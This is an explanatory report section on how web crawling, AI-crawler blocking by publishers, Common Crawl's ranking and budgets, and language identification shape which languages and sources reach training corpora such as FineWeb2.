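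News publishers block AI crawlers much more often. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. Search Engine Journal reports that CCBot was blocked most often, at 75%, followed by GPTBot at 62%. CCBot was also the most blocked crawler in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which tracks about 500 publishers, but the rate was only 41.3%, and half of the publishers block no AI crawlers.

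### Who refuses, and who stays

The share of news sites that block AI crawlers varies by country. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* examined the 15 most used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland, and was generally higher in the Global North than in the Global South. Counts that include smaller outlets suggest more variation within the Global South. *The Protocol Gap* found that 7.2% of Brazilian news sites blocked an AI crawler in November 2025. *'Extraction without compensation'* (Davis, 2026) reports that a similar count of 263 South African news sites in 2026 found 30.4%.

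This pattern raises poorer countries' share of the news in a corpus. Suppose two countries each publish a million news pages on equally sized sites, and 79% of the sites in one and 20% in the other block the crawler. The second country's share of the collected pages would rise from half to about four-fifths. Its representation ratio would improve even though nobody there had written anything new. The real effect is much smaller, because the Reuters Institute's figures cover only the biggest sites and corpora also contain years of pages from before the sites blocked the crawler.

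In South Africa, the sites that block AI crawlers are mainly large and well resourced, while small, community and vernacular outlets mostly remain open. This helps keep text in languages such as isiZulu available for training. But the South African report attributes the difference partly to small outlets' lack of technical expertise and their dependence on Google. A publisher that wants to stay out of Google's AI summaries may have to remove its pages from ordinary search results too, and a small outlet can rarely do without that traffic. Some vernacular text is therefore available only because its publishers could not easily withhold it.

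Less reliable outlets also gain relative weight as a result. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those rated low. The highly rated outlets' share of FineWeb's tokens fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. But robots.txt files don't show every refusal, because some sites block crawlers at the server. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that about a quarter of reputable news sites and a quarter of misinformation sites appeared to block Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way.

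State media show the same shift. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in FineWeb's 2013 crawls and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute a jump in 2016 to a surge in controlled outlets' pages, and a steeper one that began in late 2024 to independent broadcasters opting out. The trend depends somewhat on how outlets are labelled. These figures apply 2025 grades to every year, and with 2022 grades the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media make up well under 1% of FineWeb's English pages, so the shift is within a small category.

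Outside the news, a refusal may not be the site owner's decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. Only 0.70% of German sites opted out of AI training, compared with 3.82% of Czech ones, although Germany's leading news sites had been among the most willing to block crawlers. The difference comes mostly from software defaults. Platforms and hosting companies that opt their customers out by default accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Where a company left owners to switch on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of its sites did so. If a platform that is popular in Kenya or Bangladesh adopted such a default, a large part of the country's small-business web could opt out at once. Most of the Czech signals ask only that developers not train on the text, so CCBot can still collect it, and its use in training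 depends on whether each developer respects the request.

Studies that start from Common Crawl's own lists of sites will undercount opt-outs, because sites that block its crawler, CCBot, tend to be missing from those lists. Lawenda compared such a list with a random sample of registered Slovak domains and found that the list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs.

Blocking may remove different text from the leading laboratories' training data than from open corpora. News sites tend to block the laboratories' own crawlers less often than CCBot, and the laboratories can pay for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, and attribute this to licensing agreements. All five are large publishers in rich countries. If such deals are typical, open corpora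 understate the share of news from such countries in the laboratories' training data.

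## How Common Crawl chooses which pages to fetch

Common Crawl may never visit a site that allows its crawler, because each monthly crawl covers only a small part of the web. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

### One crawl, step by step

In *Common Crawl*, a set of slides for a winter school on language modelling, Nagel (2023) explains how the organisation's crawler works. He was its main engineer at the time.

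The crawler keeps a database of the URLs it knows. It held 25 billion in August 2023, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, a 2024 paper by Baack based on documents and on interviews with Common Crawl's director and crawl engineer. Before each crawl, the software records what happened to each URL last time and marks duplicates. It then adds candidates from three sources. About 4 billion are links from the previous crawl, and another 4 billion come from 20 million sitemaps, files in which site owners list their pages. The remaining 1.5 billion come from a short exploratory crawl, which starts from the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains and follows links for nine rounds in a single day.

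All three routes favour sites the crawler has already found. It always samples the sitemaps or home pages of top-ranking domains, but only sometimes those of lower-ranking ones. The crawler is very unlikely to find a new site that nobody links to.

The software selects about 4 billion URLs on 45 million domains from these candidates and tries to fetch them in 100 batches over 14 days. It waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, and longer if the host returns errors, so a site on an unreliable server loses pages to failed requests and is also crawled more slowly. In the crawls Nagel describes, about 3 billion fetches succeeded, from 35 million domains, so more than a fifth of the domains on the list contributed nothing. The causes included server errors, robots.txt refusals, network problems and failures of the cheap machines that Common Crawl rents.

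The crawler saves mainly HTML, the code of ordinary web pages, and rarely PDFs, so reports that a ministry or school publishes only as PDFs will be mostly missing. It also cuts off files at a size limit, which was 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since. The average page sizes reported in Nagel's slides were all below 180 kibibytes, less than a fifth of the old limit, so truncation probably affected few ordinary pages.

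Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl again took 14 days and 100 batches, but it was smaller than the crawl 13 months earlier. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, while *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 2.42 billion pages from 39 million domains. The number of pages thus fell by 12% and the number of domains by 15%.

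Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less often to pages that seldom change, which frees capacity for new pages. Even so, about two-thirds of the URLs in the August 2026 crawl were already in the archive. In 2023, the crawl engineer told Baack that repeats made up about half.

### Ranking domains by their links

Common Crawl has changed its page selection method several times. Until 2012 it used PageRank, the measure Google made famous. From 2013 to 2015 it relied on a list from the search engine blekko, which donated rankings and metadata for 140 million sites. FineWeb and other corpora that combine many years of crawls therefore contain pages selected under different rules.

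Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others. The formula is

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*),

where the sum runs over every other site *u*, and *d*(*u*, *v*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1 to its score, a site two steps away adds ½, and a site with no path to *v* adds nothing.

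Suppose six sites link directly to a city newspaper and three more are two steps away. It scores 6 × 1 + 3 × ½ = 7.5. A village newspaper with one direct link and two sites two steps away scores 1 + 2 × ½ = 2.

Baack calls the measure "flat" because it counts all sites equally, whereas in PageRank a link from an important site is worth more. Who links to a site still matters a great deal, because a link also shortens the path from every site that leads to the linking site. If the village newspaper gained a link from a site that nobody links to, its score would rise by 1. A link from a site that 1,000 others link to could raise it by 501, since each of the 1,000 would then be two steps away. One link from a prominent site can therefore lift a whole group of small sites that link only to one another and might otherwise stay near the bottom of the ranking.

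Nagel notes that the crawler also cannot access links on pages closed to it, so the ranking does not count them. If readers find a Kenyan blog through Facebook posts and WhatsApp messages, those recommendations add nothing to its score. Closed apps therefore put writing on the open web at a disadvantage too, and the effect is likely to be largest where people depend on those apps most.

Baack, who also wrote the Mozilla Foundation's report on Common Crawl, argues that automated discovery makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. This follows from how the ranking works, and he supports it by comparison with earlier criticism of PageRank. His method could not show how much of this content is missing, because he studied the organisation's values and procedures and did not count sites by community.

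His interviews show why Common Crawl accepts the trade-off. Staff told him they wanted a crawl that was diverse in language and region. The crawl engineer thought it was "reasonably representative", but admitted that he understood the web less every year. The director said that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and so collect "more junk". A low rank may be a sign of spam, but an honest site in a part of the web with few links would also rank low. Common Crawl partly offsets the ranking by raising the priority of new addresses and of those it has not fetched for a while.

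Paris and colleagues estimated how much the selection changes from one crawl to the next, using 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. A model with a permanent core of about 40% of domains, which every crawl includes, and a changing remainder fit the data much better than a model in which every domain has the same chance of selection and the same chance of disappearing. The simpler model predicts that the overlap between two crawls shrinks towards zero as the time between them grows, which did not match the data. The engineers attribute the core to links, since any reasonable policy would keep selecting well-linked sites.

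This analysis covers only domains eligible for selection and does not separate them by language or country. Common Crawl's map of links for June to August 2026 includes 119.7 million domains, and the August crawl fetched pages from just over a quarter of them. Many of the others may be dead, empty or full of spam.

### How many pages each domain can supply

A domain's rank also determines its budget, the maximum number of pages it can supply to one crawl. In 2022, the top domains could each supply up to 35 million URLs from up to 500,000 subdomains, with a limit of 150,000 URLs per host. Domains ranked below 64 million, and those the crawler had never seen, could supply up to 1,000 URLs from up to six subdomains. Budgets for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale. Paris and colleagues confirm that budgets and centrality thresholds still guide the crawl in 2026, though they give no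 current figures.

The ratio of 35,000 to 1 affects small sites less than it appears to, because a typical site comes nowhere near the limit of 1,000 pages. The August 2026 crawl averaged 65 pages per domain, and the largest domains pull that average up. For a small site such as a village school's, whether the crawler finds it at all matters more than the limit.

The budget does limit a large site with few links. If a regional newspaper has 50,000 articles and the minimum budget, one crawl could fetch at most 2% of them. Even if the crawler never fetched the same article twice, collecting them all would take 50 crawls, or about four years. A national newspaper with a hundred times the budget could supply 50,000 articles in one crawl.

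Common Crawl also limits how many subdomains it crawls from each domain, which affects blogging platforms. In a 2021 ranking, wordpress.com came 18th and blogspot.com 24th among all domains, and a blog on either shares in the platform's high rank. But each platform had more than 5 million known subdomains, usually one per blog, so a single crawl with a limit of 500,000 could reach less than 10% of them. Common Crawl set such limits because spammers create subdomains in enormous numbers. In October 2017, one network of spam sites supplied 56 million pages, or 1.5% of that month's crawl.

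### Why the crawler meets more English

Nagel lists three reasons why English may be overrepresented in the archive. All three come from how and where the crawler connects, so they can apply even when two sites have the same rank.

With each request, the crawler sends a header that requests only English, preferably American. A Kenyan bank whose website is in both English and Swahili may therefore send the English version. The crawler can still reach the Swahili pages by following links if they have their own addresses, but if both versions share an address, it will probably get only the English one.

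The crawler also runs from a data centre in Northern Virginia. Many sites guess a visitor's location from the connection and redirect American visitors to an American or English version. If a site exists only in Swahili, the crawler gets the Swahili pages regardless of its location or language header.

Finally, servers near Virginia answer faster, which favours the sites they host. The table gives Nagel's average fetch times for some country-code domains.

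| Domain | Milliseconds per 100 kibibytes | Average page size (kibibytes) | Milliseconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| .us (United States) | 651 | 138 | 895 |
| .uk (United Kingdom) | 981 | 91 | 896 |
| .de (Germany) | 892 | 125 | 1,115 |
| .in (India) | 877 | 158 | 1,382 |
| .id (Indonesia) | 1,539 | 113 | 1,737 |
| .vn (Vietnam) | 1,544 | 127 | 1,954 |
| .cn (China) | 1,838 | 63 | 1,157 |

A Vietnamese page took more than twice as long to fetch as an American one. Chinese servers were the slowest for a given amount of data, but their pages were so small that each took about as long as a German page. Indian sites sent data as fast as German ones, perhaps because many of them use servers outside India. Nagel's list includes no African country domain.

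Fetch time is probably the least important of the three. The crawler already waits at least five seconds between requests to a host, so an extra second per page hardly reduces how much it collects from one site. It would matter more if slow sites were still in the queue when a batch ran out of time. Nagel does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and says only that English is "potentially" overrepresented.

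Companies that run their own crawlers could avoid all three by crawling from several countries and requesting pages in other languages, but they have not published enough to show whether they do.

### English in the crawl and on the web

Common Crawl labelled 44.0% of its pages as English in 2018 and 46.6% in 2022. Whether it overrepresents English depends on which estimate of English's share of the web is right. The table compares the 2022 shares with three estimates. W3Techs' count of websites dates from August 2026. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT 2* reports a June 2026 survey of the million most visited sites, and its *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) gives modelled figures for the whole web.

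| Language | Common Crawl pages, 2022 | Websites (W3Techs) | Top million sites (OBDILCI) | Whole web, modelled (OBDILCI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.6% | 49.5% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Russian | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| German | 5.6% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 4.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Japanese | 4.7% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| French | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.7% |

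W3Techs and OBDILCI's survey both draw on Tranco, a list of the million most visited sites, but their estimates of English's share differ by a factor of more than two. This is mainly because W3Techs assigns each site a single language. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* shows the effect with an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages. English accounts for 25 of the pages, or 40%. But three of the five home pages are in English, so counting one language per site gives English 60% and leaves out the French and Spanish pages on those three sites.

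OBDILCI's survey software looks for every language version of a site. In June 2026 it found that 67.5% of the sites it surveyed had an English version, but that the average site had 3.4 language versions. OBDILCI puts English's share of pages at 20.1%.

OBDILCI appears to have reached that figure by giving every language version of a site equal weight, however many pages it has, since 67.5% divided by 3.41, the unrounded average, is 19.8%. A university with 10,000 pages in English and a 50-page introduction in French would count the same for both languages. OBDILCI accepts that this method favours languages whose versions are shorter, but expects the effect to be small across the whole web. If the English version is usually the fullest, English's share of pages is higher than 20%. The survey also failed to process 47% of the sites on the list, about a third of them because they blocked the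 software.

OBDILCI's explanation has a further problem. It assumes that W3Techs classifies any multilingual site with an English version as English. If so, W3Techs should have classified about 67% of sites as English, but it classified only 49.5% that way. Unless the two samples differ greatly, W3Techs must assign some of these multilingual sites to other languages.

However, W3Techs' figures have probably changed faster than the web itself. Its *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English rising from 55.6% of sites in 2015 to 63.6% in 2022, then falling to 49.4% by January 2026. OBDILCI's *English@Web* reports that W3Techs switched in 2022 from a list of 10 million sites to Tranco's list of one million, which may explain part of the fall. It also reports that some non-English sites have English text on their home pages, and that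 broken sites often display an English error message, which language-identification software could mistake for content.

Neither survey describes the whole web, because the Tranco list leans towards Western sites. Chinese makes up less than 3% of the content on the listed sites, far below Chinese speakers' share of internet users. In *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), OBDILCI prefers its own model for the whole web, which puts English at 20% to 27% of content. That model partly assumes that a language's share of content follows its share of users, so it cannot show whether Chinese speakers produce 19% of the web's pages.

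A count of pages would be better evidence. OBDILCI mentions one by the software company Netsweeper, which examined 15 billion pages and found that 20% to 30% were in English. If that range is right, English's share of Common Crawl is between 1.6 and 2.3 times its share of the web. W3Techs' figure of 49.5% would suggest no excess, but W3Techs counts sites rather than pages. English probably does make up a larger share of the crawl than of the web, but nobody has measured the difference well.

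Common Crawl's preference for prominent sites may explain some of the excess. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) found English on 59.8% of the 1,000 most visited sites and 47.8% of the top million. Common Crawl ranks sites by links, not visits, but the two rankings probably overlap.

Among the other languages, Common Crawl has less Spanish and more Russian than any of the three estimates would suggest, so not all of them fit a pattern of rich countries crowding out poor ones. These gaps hold across all three estimates even though the estimates use different units, which makes them more convincing than the figure for Chinese, where the estimates range from 1.3% to 19.0%. Russian's share was much the same in September 2025, at 6.1%.

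### Asking speakers for addresses

In December 2024, Common Crawl (2024) launched the Web Languages Project, which asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites in their own language. Common Crawl adds the suggested addresses to the seeds of its exploratory crawl. Baack had recommended a similar approach, with more collaboration and less reliance on automated discovery.

*Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports only 266 contributions from 67 people by September 2025, which added just over 4,700 URLs. Contributions in 42 languages still needed review. About three-quarters of these languages were European, and only one, Chokwe, came from sub-Saharan Africa. A project that depends on volunteers who know about Common Crawl tends to attract people who already have good internet access.

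The 4,700 URLs could add many more pages than their number suggests, because the crawler can follow links from one seed to a whole site. If every URL belonged to a different new domain, and each domain filled the 2022 minimum budget of 1,000 pages, the project would add 4.7 million pages, or 0.2% of a crawl of more than 2 billion. That would hardly change English's share, but it could greatly increase a small language's. Māori made up 0.0014% of the September 2025 crawl, or about 33,000 pages, so 35 new Māori sites with full budgets would double it. However, few Māori sites are that large, and many that are may already be in the archive.

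Adding a site as a seed helps the crawler find it but does not raise its rank. A contributed site that no other site links to still gets only the minimum crawl budget and competes with better-linked sites for a place in each month's crawl.

Common Crawl had not announced any measurement of the project's effect by November 2026. Skrenta's update for the second quarter of that year mentions continuing work on underrepresented languages but gives no figures. A simple test would be to compare how many pages the crawler fetched from the contributed domains before and after volunteers suggested them, and to compare similar sites that nobody suggested over the same period.

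Common Crawl also plans to train a small language classifier to help the crawler decide which pages to fetch. The crawler could then fetch more pages in Hausa or Khmer, regardless of how many sites link to them, provided the classifier recognises those languages.

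## How language identification loses and mislabels text

Developers sort crawled pages by language before they apply most of their filters. Most pages have no language label, so software predicts the language from the text. The prediction is usually right for English or Russian. For a language with few pages online, the software may miss much of what its speakers wrote, and most of the text it labels as that language may be in another language or not in any language.

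### How an identifier works

The identifiers that developers run over whole crawls mostly use short strings of letters, not grammar or meaning. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani et al., 2023) describes the identifier that FineWeb2's developers later used. It breaks a text into character n-grams, in this case runs of two to five characters. The Swahili word *habari* ("news"), for example, contains *ha*, *hab* and *abari*. In training, the software learns a list of numbers for each n-gram. To label a new text, it averages the lists for the text's n-grams, and a simple classifier turns the average into a probability for each language. GlotLID was trained on sentences in 1,832 languages, but its developers claim reasonable performance for only 1,665.

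A language identifier always gives some language the highest score, even for a page of garbled code. Developers therefore set a confidence threshold and discard text whose best score falls below it. A higher threshold removes more mislabeled text but also discards more correctly labeled text.

Penedo and colleagues set each language's threshold in FineWeb2 at one standard deviation below the median score of the pages labelled as that language, with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. Swahili got the minimum, which still removed 64% of the pages labelled Swahili. A small model trained on the remaining pages scored 10.9% on Swahili tests, against 8.8% for one trained on all the pages. Most of the discarded pages were therefore probably not usable Swahili, though the test scores cannot show how many were. The rule worked less well for Hindi. It removed more than a fifth of the pages, while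 models did best when 5% to 10% were removed, although the differences between the models were small.

### Why rare languages fill up with other text

An identifier's recall for a language is the share of that language's pages it labels correctly. Its false positive rate is the share of all other pages it wrongly labels as that language. These two rates and how common the language is determine precision, the share of pages with that label that are in the language.

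Suppose a crawl has *N* pages and a fraction *x* of them are in the language. With recall *r*, the identifier finds *r*·*x*·*N* of them. With false positive rate *f*, it also gives the label to *f*·(1 − *x*)·*N* pages in other languages. Dividing the correct pages by all the labelled pages cancels *N*:

precision = *r*·*x* / (*r*·*x* + *f*·(1 − *x*))

When a language makes up a tiny share of web pages, false positives can outnumber the pages actually in that language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a language with 10,000 pages among 100 billion. With a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the identifier finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pages and mislabels about 10 million others. Less than 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the language. The same identifier could reach 99% precision on a test set with equal amounts of text in each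 language.

That example is deliberately extreme. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured an average false positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages. Suppose a language accounts for 100,000 pages in a crawl of 2 billion, or 0.005%, and recall is 95%. The identifier would find 95,000 of those pages and wrongly assign about 120,000 others to the language, so precision would be 44%. To reach 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0005%, less than a tenth of GlotLID's average.

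False positive rates vary widely between languages, which an average doesn't show. Common Crawl labels its pages with CLD2, an older language identifier, which labeled 0.0014% of the September 2025 crawl as Māori. That figure includes any false positives, so CLD2's false positive rate for Māori cannot be much above 0.0014%. The rate can be far higher for a language that closely resembles a much bigger one.

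Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, is related to Tibetan. When Kargaran and colleagues tested GlotLID on equal amounts of text in each language, 91% of what it labelled Dzongkha was correct. They then multiplied the text in several languages by 100 to imitate the imbalance of the web. With the extra Tibetan, only 9% of the text labelled Dzongkha was correct. Tibetan is not a dominant language online, so Dzongkha labels are probably more accurate in practice. Spanish showed the opposite effect on another test set, where the text labelled Spanish went from 34% correct to almost entirely correct because it now included much more real Spanish.

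### What happened in a crawl of 100 billion pages

Caswell and colleagues at Google were trying to build a web corpus in 1,000 languages. They ran an identifier covering 224 languages on about 100 billion web pages. On clean test text, the identifier had a median F1 of 96.8%, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high. They then asked people who spoke each language, or a closely related one, to check samples from 17 of the resulting corpora. In the median corpus, only 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language.

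Many of the errors came from the n-grams. Half of the corpus for Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The strings *essa*, *ess* and *sa* are among the most common in Oromo, so the software labeled English pages about essays as Oromo. Most of the text labeled Chechen was Russian with a space between letters, and the corpora for Aymara, an Andean language, and Turkmen were mainly text that had not displayed properly.

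Labels were more accurate for some languages because they have their own script. Almost 99% of the text labelled Divehi, the language of the Maldives, was in Divehi. Cherokee also has its own script, but only 16% of the text labelled Cherokee was in Cherokee, because people online use Cherokee letters to decorate English text.

### How identifiers do on web text today

Open corpora had similar problems. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited 205 language-specific corpora from five public datasets. According to a summary in *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026), more than 8% of the samples were in the wrong language and another 10% were not language at all. Two well-known datasets of that generation, OSCAR and mC4, used identifiers that covered 176 and 107 languages, so the results are a poor guide to corpora sorted with newer tools.

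CommonLID tests the newer tools on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, to mark which parts of crawled documents were in their languages. The finished test set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. Only 13% of the original lines had more than one annotator, and 2.3% of those showed real disagreement.

The table compares eight identifiers on CommonLID and on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences. The first two score columns include only the languages each identifier covers. The last column includes all 109 languages in CommonLID, with a score of zero for each language an identifier doesn't cover.

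| Identifier | F1, clean text | F1, web text | CommonLID languages covered | F1, web text, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 60.4 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 49.5 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 46.4 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 34.3 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | 9.2 |

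Every identifier did worse on web text, and GlotLID's score fell by 28 points. The two test sets contain different languages, so the type of text may not explain the whole drop. In its summary, Common Crawl reports that the best system reaches only 60 F1, which is GlotLID's score when unsupported languages count as zero.

CLD2 also leads among covered languages partly because of which languages it covers. On 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, with text from all the test sets combined, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7. A developer who cares about a particular language needs the results for that language, and *CommonLID Update* (Burchell, 2026) announced a public leaderboard that lists them for nine identifiers.

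On a smaller sample from the combined test sets, OpenAI's large language model GPT-5 scored 91.8 on the 76 shared languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. But on African languages it scored only 66.6, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. GlotLID had an advantage here because the combined test sets include Bible text similar to its training data. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, but running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running GlotLID.

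Even CommonLID probably overstates how well language identifiers perform. The team used three identifiers, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID, to choose the Common Crawl pages that volunteers would check, and added pages from an existing dataset sorted by another identifier. A Hausa page that none of these tools recognised as Hausa was therefore unlikely to enter the test, where it would have lowered their measured recall. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but choosing pages at random was impractical. For a language that makes up 0.005% of the web, a volunteer would have to look through about 20,000 random pages to find one. Even with the identifiers' help, some volunteers had little to label because there were so few documents in their languages.

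### Related languages and unexpected alphabets

Some sentences are correct in two languages. *Je to obrovský problém* means "It is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak. For CHALIS, Tichý and Libovický collected such sentences for four pairs of European languages, had native speakers or advanced students check them, and recorded which language each identifier assigned to them.

| Sentences valid in both | GlotLID's choice | OpenLID's choice |
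|---|---|---|
| Czech and Slovak | 83% Czech, 17% Slovak | 91% Czech, 9% Slovak |
| Portuguese and Galician | 97% Portuguese, 2% Galician | 68% Portuguese, 31% Galician |
| Spanish and Catalan | 81% Spanish, 12% Catalan | 72% Spanish, 1% Catalan |
| Danish and Norwegian | 43% Danish, 57% Norwegian | 29% Danish, 67% Norwegian |

Where one language has far more speakers, language identifiers mostly assign ambiguous text to it. One exception is fastText, which assigned 62% of the ambiguous Czech–Slovak sentences to Slovak. The ambiguous sentences average only six to eight words, and a whole page would usually contain something that distinguishes the two languages, so the bias probably matters most for short posts and comments.

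A Galician post mislabeled as Portuguese may still end up in a model's training data, since multilingual corpora include plenty of Portuguese. But it won't be counted as Galician, and it will have to pass filters set for Portuguese.

Language identifiers do much worse on text in an unexpected alphabet. Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian text from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID recognised none of it. CLD3 recognised some of the Russian and Bulgarian. All four failed completely on Kazakh in Arabic letters. The conversions were automatic, so the results don't show how often people write this way. But Caswell and colleagues note that many languages whose official script isn't Latin also have informal spellings in Latin letters, and people may well use these most in casual writing. Removing accents did less damage, and most of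 the identifiers still scored above 0.8 out of 1 on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese.

### Learning a language from the Bible

A language identifier must be trained on correctly labelled text in each language it covers. For most languages outside the few hundred with the most text, this labelled text is mainly religious. GlotLID's training data includes Bible translations and Jehovah's Witnesses publications, along with Wikipedia, news and other sources that cover fewer languages.

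An identifier trained this way learns the n-grams of scripture. Another page of scripture contains the same names and phrases, so it scores highly. A page about football in the same language is full of players' names, English loanwords and slang, so it may fall below the threshold or get another language's label. Researchers could ask speakers to check a sample of the pages that GlotLID rejected or assigned to other languages. The results could show how much this bias, rather than a real shortage of other text, accounts for the Bible pages in FineWeb2's small corpora.

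Ordinary tests cannot reveal the bias in many languages because the test text is religious too. GlotLID scores 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages, but much of that text is probably similar or identical to its training data. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently evaluate identifiers meaningfully for the languages with the least text.

GlotLID performed well on Tetum, a language of East Timor, when the text came from the same sources as its training data. But in tests on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it labeled no sentences as Tetum. The declaration is formal and carefully edited, so a teenager's blog would presumably be even harder to identify.

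Small Wikipedias are flawed as training data because their editors often copy English articles, intending to translate them later. While building FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues noticed 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. Most of it was English and German. Their filter required each page to contain at least two common Dagbani words, but they had taken the word list from Dagbani Wikipedia, and it included English words. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

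### Dialects, mixed languages and languages without a label

GlotLID's current version covers about 1,880 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Text in the others either scores below the confidence threshold or gets the label of a similar language. Most of Google's "Uyghur" corpus, for example, was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the identifier had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic. Broader coverage reduces such errors, and GlotLID now has labels for unknown scripts and common kinds of noise. Many of the roughly 5,000 missing languages have little or no writing online, so the share of text lost this way is much smaller than the share of languages missing.

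Dialects are harder to identify, because even people disagree about their boundaries. When two CommonLID volunteers gave the same line different labels, both labels were usually kinds of Arabic. On a clean test set with several Arabic varieties, only 18% of the text that GlotLID labelled Standard Arabic was Standard Arabic. Najdi, spoken in Saudi Arabia, was the largest source of errors. Someone counting all Arabic together can ignore these mistakes, but they matter to someone asking whether a corpus contains the Arabic that Moroccans or Egyptians use with their friends.

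Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that language identifiers do worse on social media text and non-standard varieties of English, and pages from Asia can score too low as English for inclusion in an English corpus.

Many bilingual people switch languages within a page or a sentence, and a single label cannot describe such text. Google's team labelled each sentence, found the most common language on the page, and kept only the sentences in that language. If a Kenyan blogger wrote mainly in English and quoted her grandmother in Kikuyu, this method would delete the quotation. FineWeb2 labels whole documents, so it would keep the quotation but count it as English or Kikuyu, depending on the page's overall score. CLD2 can report up to three languages per page, so a corpus builder could use it to keep mixed pages and count them separately.

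### Checking for words that only one language uses

Developers can remove many of the false positives with a second, word-based test. Caswell and colleagues tried two versions. One deletes a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words are on a list of known words in the language. This removes English essays from an Oromo corpus but not English from a Nigerian Pidgin corpus, because Pidgin shares most of its vocabulary with English. The other keeps a sentence only if it contains a distinctive word, such as the Pidgin *wetin* ("what"). The team also trained a larger neural identifier, partly on the noisy crawl. The table gives the share of sentences in the right language after each method.

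| Corpus | No filter | Known words | Distinctive words | Neural identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Aymara | 2% | 86% | 76% | 95% |
| Bhojpuri | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Swiss German | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Median of languages tested | 5.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 71.2% |

No method was best for every language. Bhojpuri and Swiss German have large relatives, Hindi and German, and word lists did nothing for them.

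Penedo and colleagues adapted the distinctive-word test for FineWeb2. They counted a word as distinctive of a language if more than 85% of its occurrences across all languages were in that language. They defined a corpus's contamination as the share of its documents without any distinctive words, and about a third of some 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%. In those languages, they deleted the documents without distinctive words unless the web address contained a clue to the language, such as *naija* or *.ng* for Nigerian Pidgin.

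They then asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents in each of three languages.

| Language | In the right language before filtering | After filtering | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter made the Bavarian data usable. It raised the share of genuine Gilaki text thirteenfold, but almost three-quarters of the text labeled Gilaki was still not Gilaki. The Moroccan Arabic data barely improved, and the filter deleted one in nine of its genuine documents. FineWeb2 labels 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic. If the audit's estimate that 4.1% are genuine applies to them, only about 98,000 are really in the language.

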